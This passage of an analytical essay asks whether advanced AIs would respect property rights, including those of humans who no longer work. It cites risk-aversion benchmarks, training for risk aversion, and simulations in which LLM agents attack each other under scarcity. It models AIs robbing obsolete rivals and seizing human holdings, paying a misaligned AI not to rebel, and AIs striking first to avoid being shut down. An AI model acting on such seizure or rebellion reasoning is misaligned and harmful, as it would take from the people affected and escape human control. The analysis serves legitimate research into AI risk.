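Assadi expects future AIs to be in roughly this position. In the interview with Filan, Assadi argued that even useful AIs will expect to become obsolete one day while still owning what they have saved, so they will not want a norm that allows others to rob the useless. Assadi added that AIs might want to retire, but did not rest the argument on this. Filan replied that anyone building an AI to work would prefer one without that wish. Assadi also considered whether AIs could avoid obsolescence through continual upgrades. An AI that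 expected to keep up would have less reason to fear being robbed next.

In the common model, a player who loses power may regain it, but an obsolete AI model probably won't. Suppose that every AI model leads for 10 weeks and then lives on its savings for 90, receiving 1 unit per week throughout. At any time there are nine retired models. A leader that robs them all gains 90 units during its lead and, if later leaders do the same, loses 90 in retirement. The gain comes first, so a risk-neutral AI model that discounts the future at all will rob them. A patient one with logarithmic utility won't, because 10 weeks of high income don't make up for 90 weeks with almost none. So the prospect of obsolescence, like turnover of power, isn't enough by itself to secure property rights.

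The prospect of termination can make even a risk-neutral AI more careful. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that may be forced to stop once their resources run out, and point out that this changes how a rational agent behaves. Suppose that in the weekly illustration any AI left with nothing shuts down permanently and a new rival always replaces it. Seizure is then worth an average of 0.25 per week to a risk-neutral leader, compared with 1 for respect, because a leader that seizes will lose everything when it loses its lead. But if no new rival appears, the threat of termination makes seizure safer, because robbing the current rival shuts it down and leaves no one to take the lead.

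### How language models choose between gambles

If leads last seven weeks, the illustration requires a γ of only 0.12. The best current evidence on whether AIs meet this requirement comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). They asked models to choose between a certain sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying more or less, and looked for the certain sum at which a model switched. In one set of questions, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million.

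At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at about 15 percent less than its average payoff. The table converts such results into values of γ, assuming that a model treats the payoff as everything it will have.

| Model | γ at an average of $10 | γ at an average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

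All four models are more cautious at high stakes, and a seizure would be a high-stakes choice. In the illustration, each would refrain from seizing at $10 million even if leads lasted 28 weeks. Two less capable models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed close to risk neutral at every stake.

Other results from the same work are less reassuring. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) or nothing, GPT-4.1 switched to a guaranteed payment at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, as a risk-neutral model would, since the offers rose in whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose the larger of that and the guaranteed payment. In support of this, they found that older models were closer to risk neutral when they could explain their reasoning or see all the offers together. Opus 5 departs from the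 trend, and its successor, Opus 5.5, is so cautious that it often refuses.

They also told the models that the tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI received, which is closer to what an AI might want to seize. Several models, including Opus 5, became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 chose exactly as before.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found risk aversion in all twelve models it studied, most of which were older or smaller models. Each model was given the average return and spread of two portfolios and had to choose one by answering with a single letter. The strength of the risk aversion varied nearly fourfold across models. The paper uses a different measure from γ, but its estimates would correspond to a γ of roughly 0.7 to 3 if the portfolio were all that the model owned and the average return were 10 percent.

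These findings are compatible if models are cautious when they answer at once and closer to risk neutral when they calculate. An AI considering a seizure would have plenty of time to calculate, so quick answers are probably a worse guide to what it would do. But some measurements conflict on which models avoid risk. In an experiment with red and blue boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini were more risk averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk seeking.

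The answers also depend on things that shouldn't matter. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others, the strength of a model's preference between the original two often changed. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, but a plan to seize everything might have a small chance of an enormous payoff. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

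### The Kelly argument

Kelly's rule, which the LessWrong commenter had in mind, applies to an agent that repeatedly bets part of its wealth. Each bet multiplies its wealth by some factor, so its long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors. An agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible will therefore choose as if it had logarithmic utility, whatever it wants the wealth for.

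Suppose a coin toss either triples the stake or loses it. An agent that bets everything every time will have, on average, 58 times its original wealth after ten rounds, but only because it has one chance in 1,024 of having 59,049 times as much; otherwise it has nothing. An agent that follows the Kelly rule bets a quarter of its wealth each time. It will have, on average, only 3.2 times its original wealth after ten rounds, but it never goes broke.

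The argument fails for an AI whose goal is linear in resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make twice as many with twice the resources, cares about the average number, so it prefers 58 to 3.2 and bets everything. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same objection to Kelly's rule as advice for investors. He argued that fast long-run growth is a reason to follow the rule only for someone who wants what the rule maximises.

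Nearly all reckless agents will go broke, but this may not leave the world to the Kelly bettors, because the few reckless survivors could hold more wealth than all the Kelly bettors combined. If 1,024 agents each bet everything on separate tosses for ten rounds, an average of one will survive, with 59,049 units if it started with one. The same number of Kelly bettors would have about 3,300 units between them. Competition would favour cautious AIs only if a single lucky winner couldn't use its wealth to dominate the rest.

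### Training AIs to avoid risk

Developers might not have to leave an AI's attitude to risk to chance. Forethought proposes that they train AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α measures how much it dislikes risk. A CARA agent would make the same choice between two gambles whether it was rich or poor. Its γ is αw, which grows with its wealth. In Forethought's main example α is 0.01 per dollar, so γ is 1 at a wealth of $100 and 10 at $1,000.

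Such an AI is nearly risk neutral about small amounts. If the function applies to weekly income and leads last seven weeks, the leader in the illustration holds back only if each AI earns more than about $15 per week. As the economy grew, AIs with CARA would become steadily more reluctant to gamble with what they had, while the logarithmic AI's reluctance would stay the same.

Forethought aims to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, to cooperate. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and that people are 51 percent likely to pay it as promised if it cooperates. With an α of 0.01, it will cooperate for $394, even if a successful rebellion would bring it the whole universe. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about 10 cents per day. But no payment is enough if the AI is more confident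 of winning than of receiving the money. In the common model, risk aversion fails in the same way when power is permanent.

An AI can also be too risk averse. An AI with a much higher α would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of getting $394. It would never attempt a coup, but it might constantly steal small amounts, and under a strict trigger strategy even a petty theft would cause a collapse.

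An AI might also drop its caution when many copies of it face the same choice. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each choose between $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and every copy cares only about the total. The certain option brings in $40,000, while the gambles will almost certainly bring in between $45,000 and $55,000, so copies with logarithmic utility will all gamble. Forethought prefers CARA partly because a CARA agent that rejects one such gamble also rejects a thousand independent ones. In any case, copies couldn't spread the risk of a seizure in this way, because they would all lose power together when a better model arrived.

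Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil CARA in four open models. They gave one copy of each model a description of a risk-averse character, and trained another copy to respond the same way without seeing the description. Two of Google's Gemma models became almost as cautious as the copies that could see the description, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When the decision took a different form, such as a choice made through a software tool, the best Qwen versions did better than models trained on the standard questions.

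As a side effect of the training, all four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If this reflects a lower δ, it works against the higher γ, though a logarithmic AI in the illustration could become far more impatient before it chose to seize. The caution also might not fully extend to a real opportunity to take power, and nobody can safely test whether it would. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned on small gambles carried over only partly to enormous ones.

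### What AIs gain from secure holdings

In the illustration, gains of 7 percent are required if leads last seven weeks and AIs are risk neutral. The LessWrong commenter's doubt about specialisation applies most clearly to copies of one model, because they have the same skills and no copy has a natural advantage over another in any task.

But even identical workers can gain from dividing their work. Suppose two copies of an AI have two projects, and each copy needs an hour a day to load the background for each project it works on. In an eight-hour day, a copy that works on both projects produces for six hours, while a copy that works on only one produces for seven, about 17 percent more. Differences between AIs could add to this gain. Assadi expects a division of labour among AIs of several types and levels of ability, much as human firms employ people with different training.

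It is less clear whether these gains restrain anyone, because g includes only gains that a seizure would destroy. Two copies of an AI with the same goals can divide their work without owning anything separately. And an AI that seizes a rival's computers may be able to fill them with copies of itself and use them as well as the rival did. An AI that can copy its own skills may therefore need its victims less than the British needed Indian farmers.

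Gains from investment are more robust, because they don't require AIs to differ. Suppose a data centre costs 100 units and yields 40 per year for four years. An AI whose property is safe will build it and make a profit of 60. An AI that expects to lose half the yield to whoever is strong will get back only 80, so it won't build. Assadi gives the example of a restaurant owner who stops cleaning the floors because they expect the restaurant to be confiscated. Large projects such as chip factories take years to repay their cost, so an advanced economy may lose more from insecure property than a simple one.

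Russian industrial output fell to a fifth under War Communism. If insecurity alone had caused that fall, the gain g would be 400 percent. War caused part of it, but if insecurity accounted for even a twentieth of that figure, g would be 20 percent, which is more than the illustration requires for seven-week leads but not enough for leads of 28 weeks or more.

### Agents in simulated anarchy

Researchers have also observed how language models behave in simulated worlds. In an early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues ran a survival game in which the agents could work, trade or rob one another. At first the agents fought, much as Hobbes imagined people would without a government. Later they submitted to a single sovereign and became peaceful. As with Duffy and Kim's student governments, an enforcer protected property, so the peace wasn't self-enforcing. The language model's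 training data also probably included many discussions of Hobbes's theory, so the agents may have been acting it out.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested newer models in a world where agents needed energy to live and could share it or kill for it. The agents often shared when energy was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked in as many as 80 percent of cases. A low floor makes a risk-averse leader in the common model more careful, but caution can't protect an agent that will starve tomorrow unless it attacks today.

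Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reports on a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each player does better by letting only the others contribute. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated much less than some ordinary language models. This resembles the drift towards risk neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues found, since in both cases the newer kind of model seems more inclined to work out which choice benefits it most. Such a model would respect property only as long as it calculated that doing so was in its interest, and it would detect sooner than other models when that changed.

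## Would the equilibrium protect humans who own property but no longer produce?

In a world where AIs do all the work, a retired teacher who owns a flat and some shares in an index fund makes nothing that any AI would buy. She won't regain power, and everyone has expected this for years, so no AI needs to treat her well in case she is strong one day. The persistence of power between AIs and humans, q, is 1, and at that value risk aversion no longer restrains the strong. Gains from security don't protect her directly, because an economy that doesn't use her work loses nothing when she stops working. She is safe only if robbing her would alarm other owners whose work and investment the AIs do need.

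### What a seizure puts at risk

A simple test, again only an illustration, shows how much alarm it would take. An AI owner has holdings of 1 and could take human holdings worth h. With probability θ, the spillover probability, this seizure destroys respect for everyone's property. The AI then loses the loot and a share ℓ of what it had before. Otherwise it keeps everything. A risk-neutral AI expects to gain (1−θ)h and to lose θℓ, so it refrains if

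θ ≥ h/(h+ℓ).

The table shows the lowest θ that protects the humans.

| Human holdings (h) | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.5, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 33% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 71% | 24% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 50% |

If a collapse would cost the AI half of its holdings, a 9 percent chance that seizing human property would trigger one is enough to protect human holdings worth 5 percent of the AI's. If humans own as much as the AI does, the chance must be 67 percent. Risk aversion helps somewhat because the AI now faces a risk of loss, though that risk comes from other AIs and not from the teacher.

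Growth of the AI economy can lower h. If humans and AIs start with equal holdings, and AI holdings double each year while human holdings grow by 10 percent, h is about 0.05 after five years. But Roko advised buying an index fund, which rises with the economy. If people follow this advice successfully, h will stay high and their property will still be worth taking.

The test also assumes that the AIs share what they take. If humans owned as much as 1,000 equally rich AIs combined, and one of those AIs could take all human property for itself, its own h would be 1,000. It would refrain only if collapse were 99.95 percent likely. The other 999 would bear nearly all the losses from a collapse, so they would have to restrain it to protect themselves.

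Humans could lower h themselves by threatening to destroy what the AIs want. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple advanced AI chip production if AIs attacked. They think this would hurt AIs far more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. If humans could destroy half of the loot, the 67 percent in the table would fall to 50. The threat is fairly credible, because people who are about to lose everything have little reason not to carry it out.

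### Which rule would the other owners infer?

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell there, so she cares mostly about whether the inhabitants obey laws that protect her savings. Hanson expects humans to do well, however strange the machines' values are, if the machines apply the same law to humans as to each other. This leaves open why the machines would keep applying their law to people they don't need.

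Assadi answers with the example of Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because a total expropriation would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy.

The test suggests that Alaska is a weaker example than it looks. American households own more than $150 trillion, so h is below 0.01, and with ℓ at 0.5 the other states should refrain from taking Alaskans' property if they see even a 1.3 percent chance of collapse. Alaska shows that a rich majority has little reason to rob a small minority, which is poor evidence about humans who still own half of everything. Filan raised two further differences in the interview with Assadi, which are that Alaskans would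 resist and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in an Alaskan's place.

As with the robbed sect, how much the seizure of human property would alarm other owners depends on the rule they infer from it. If they infer that anyone who no longer works can lose their property, every AI that expects to become obsolete is threatened, but no AI is threatened if the rule applies only to humans. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that others will infer the rule about work, and that collapse would follow in half of those cases. Then θ is 15 percent, which is high enough to protect human holdings of 0.05 but not 0.25.

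Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to infer the narrower rule. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he is a thief. AIs could take humans' property and still respect one another's, just as people who respected their neighbours' property still took the dodo's island.

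Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has argued that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, if people could explain the job and the wage. Humans can understand offers from AIs, but the teacher still couldn't trade with them because she has nothing to sell.

Filan pressed the comparison with pigs, which presumably don't want to die. People kill them anyway, without worrying that this sets an example for AIs that may one day be stronger than people. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. That difference is real, but many people who do think about future AIs still eat pork, so awareness of a possible precedent needn't change how anyone acts.

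Some AIs might never become obsolete, and so have no reason to fear either rule. Assadi argued that a strike could restrain even these AIs. Suppose they do 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the strong AIs seized humans' property, the weaker ones might worry that they were next and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the strong AIs could take the weaker AIs' computers and fill them with copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi responded that the weaker AIs might wreck their own data centres first. If small, cheap models are always best at simple repetitive work, the strong AIs would only have to build more of them.

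A strike over wages, however, is a milder threat than a collapse. If the weaker AIs' wages rose by a quarter, the strong would lose about 10 percent of the economy's output. That is the column for ℓ = 0.1, where protecting human holdings of 0.05 requires a θ of 33 percent.

### Could AIs do without humans' property law?

Assadi accepts that the argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which property rights belong only to a single superintelligent AI, only to entities with superhuman powers of coordination, or only to AIs.

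A single AI that could do everything by itself would have no other owners to alarm, so θ would be 0. In *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen asks readers to imagine being such an AI and choosing whether to keep the universe or give it to people who may later replace them with another AI. Roko's claim gives a selfish AI no reason to hand anything over. If its developers had trained it to obey the law, property might survive because the AI wants to protect it. But the AI would then be an enforcer, and Roko's claim is about property that doesn't need one.

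Assadi therefore has to argue that a single dominant AI is unlikely. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Once AIs do the research, better software means more research. If r is 2, each doubling of total effort takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer, and progress slows.

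Estimates of r are below 1 for soybean yields, as for most research that can be measured well, but range from 2.5 to 5 for semiconductors. Assadi thinks r for AI in recent years is about equally likely to be above or below 1. But recent progress also depended on more chips and more data, and in a rapid explosion AIs would have to use existing chips and generate their own data. Assadi therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares say the outcome is hard to predict, and add that several AIs could become one without an explosion, by merging or by jointly building a successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

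The dispute about coordination depends on how well AIs can check one another. Property rights help owners who can't be sure of one another's intentions, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better methods. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal. If today's designs make this too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

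Assadi doubts that this would work so well. Private information and commitment problems can stop even perfectly rational parties from reaching or keeping an agreement. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI couldn't prove its honesty by sharing its weights. Two AIs could build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement, but either might hide a back door in it.

Even inspection that is far from perfect would harm the teacher, because an AI only needs to know whether its partner distinguishes between humans and AIs. If it can check this, θ falls. The damage from a collapse, ℓ, may fall too, because AIs that can inspect one another would rebuild trust sooner. If ℓ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the θ needed to protect human holdings of 0.25 rises from 33 to 71 percent.

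Assadi asks why AIs would unite against humans to keep property for AIs alone, rather than form coalitions that include humans or divide among themselves. Most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and today's models don't have a particularly alien culture. But Assadi says that keeping AIs as slaves would make the division obvious. In 1804, after the revolution that freed Haiti's slaves, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained. But AIs could seize human property without a war of extermination, just by agreeing on who counts as an owner, as American slaveholders did.

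### Trade up to the last job

Salib and Goldstein rely on trade instead. In their basic game, humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Enforceable contracts add a second option, which is trade. The two sides can enforce a sale of vaccines or computing time, though not a contract not to destroy each other, since no court would survive a breach. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

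This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day meets this condition if it weights next year at least about 80 percent as much as this year.

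The bigger difficulty is that humans may run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses all value. By their numbers, it could fail while people still have years of work left, because even a perfectly patient AI will attack once it expects fewer than 1,667 further trades. And if everyone knew the date on which the last human job would disappear, the threat of losing trade would stop deterring an attack long before then, as in other games with a known last round.

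Salib and Goldstein think human labour may stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI could likewise hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save its computing power for more valuable work. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, the electricity that keeps people warm and fed may be worth more to the AI than their work, in which case it does better to let them starve.

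Comparative advantage also protects workers rather than owners. In the example, someone who took the accountant's house could still hire her, probably for less than $300, because she would need the money more. The teacher no longer works, so comparative advantage gives an AI no reason to let her keep her flat.

### People who can see the end coming

Humans could act before they became useless. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account of war to humans and AIs, and expects private information and commitment problems to be especially severe between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and they can jump suddenly when developers add data and computing power or when AIs improve themselves.

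If AIs promise to respect human property thirty years from now, a rising power is making a promise to a declining one. People may therefore prefer to shut the AIs down while they still can, and the AIs may strike first to prevent it. War may break out because people foresee their own obsolescence, long before anyone is as helpless as the teacher.

The costs of war could still give a weak side some bargaining power. In an example by Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting. If humans instead had only a 1 percent chance, AIs would expect 79.2 percent from a war, so they would accept a peace that left humans with as much as 20.8 percent. But if humans owned half of everything, the AIs could credibly demand most of that half, and they could bargain for humans to keep even less than 20.8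 percent.

Goldstein's third cause of war is a lack of focal points. Enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or prisoners, which requires both sides to have cities or soldiers to capture. AIs may have no cities, soldiers, civilians or territory. If AIs owned property, they and humans could limit a war by leaving each other's property alone, and that limit would apply equally to both sides. This would support Assadi's case for giving AIs property.

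Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory to create more such similarities. This could backfire for the teacher, because a border may help two societies avoid war, but it also makes it easy to tell whose property is whose, which lowers θ.

### Taxing people out of their homes

AIs might not need to break any law to take human property. Goldstein also suggests that citizenship for AIs could make war less likely. If each citizen had one vote in the LessWrong objection's scenario of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs, humans would have 0.1 percent of the votes. The AIs could then tax land according to what it would earn as a site for server racks, and the teacher would owe that tax on her flat.

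Savings can run out even if they earn a higher rate than the tax grows, so Roko's answer that savings would grow faster than the tax isn't quite enough. Suppose the teacher has savings of 100 that earn 10 percent a year, her land tax is 2 in the first year, and she has no other expenses. Her savings last forever if the tax grows by no more than 8 percent a year. If it grows by 9 percent, still less than her savings earn, the money runs out in the 76th year. At 15 percent, it runs out in the 29th.

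Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse case, in which humans have the votes and might tax AIs. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, but few governments tax them ruinously, because governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them. A foreign company can stop investing, but the teacher has already made her investments. If she moved out of her flat, the AIs would gain a site for their servers.

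Land taxes are especially dangerous to the teacher because they do so little damage to anyone else. Economists have long favoured them because nobody can respond by producing less land. The same is true of a tax on atoms. AIs would keep building factories even if they expected these taxes to rise, so ℓ would be close to 0. A heavy tax on shares would discourage saving and investment, so the teacher's index fund is safer than her flat, as long as the tax on shares can't single out humans.

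A tax can also take property in steps. If humans own as much as the AIs, a tax that takes a tenth of human holdings makes h equal to 0.1. With ℓ at 0.5, the AIs refrain if they think the tax has at least a 17 percent chance of destroying respect for property. This threshold is much lower than the 67 percent for taking everything at once, but owners are used to taxes, and few would conclude from one more that property is no longer respected.

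While people still make the laws, they could try to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law attach duties to AIs' rights, including a duty not to buy weapons or political influence. AIs that violated these duties could lose money or permission to trade. But once AIs do all the work, it is hard to see who would enforce these penalties.

Humans could lose their property without being killed, however. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said that most of the matter people control is not in their bodies, so AIs would gain very little by killing people for their atoms. Suppose human holdings total 1 and people need only 0.01 to live on. If ℓ is 0.5, a 2 percent chance of collapse would deter AIs from taking that last 0.01, but protecting the full holdings would require a 67 percent chance. A fairly weak fear of precedent might therefore keep the teacher alive, but in a small room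 and without her flat or her shares.

### Growing up in one economy

Whether AIs see the teacher as an owner like themselves may depend on how the two societies meet. Assadi guesses that expropriation is most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encounters human society, as the British encountered the Tasmanians. It is less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also employ humans.

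Assadi expects the gradual path because AIs' abilities are so uneven. As with people, an AI that is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, but the pattern is different. In early 2026 the best models could solve mathematics olympiad problems yet struggled to book a flight. So there may never be a single moment when AIs go from being too weak to take part in the economy to being too strong to need it. In between, they would hold shares, sign contracts and lend money under human law, and Assadi thinks they would still be bound by that law once human labour was worthless.

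Under such a system, parties with very different abilities can coexist. A man who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi told Filan that this depends on both having started out in the same property system. It also depends on courts, which are stronger than Amazon. For the comparison to support Roko's claim, the ice cream seller would have to be safe in a world where Amazon and companies like it served as the courts.

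If AI and human finances are integrated, a clumsy seizure of human property will hurt AIs too, for example when they have lent money against human land or own half the shares in a fund and humans own the other half. But AIs could take over the titles and leave the debts in place, and they would have decades to separate their holdings from those of humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect inherited law to last. They imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice and require the humans to obey decisions the mice make by running across a board. One can be confident that the humans would take over, even without knowing when or how, because the mice can't enforce the laws.

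However, weak owners don't always lose their property. Dead people can't sue or trade, yet courts usually carry out their wills. One reason people support this is that they expect to die too and want their own wishes respected. An AI that expects to retire on its savings has a similar reason to protect the teacher, if others would treat both of them as retired owners. An AI that expects to keep upgrading itself forever, or to belong to a class that nobody would confuse with the teacher's, is more like the citizens of the mouse city, who don't expect to become mice and so don't have this reason to protect them.
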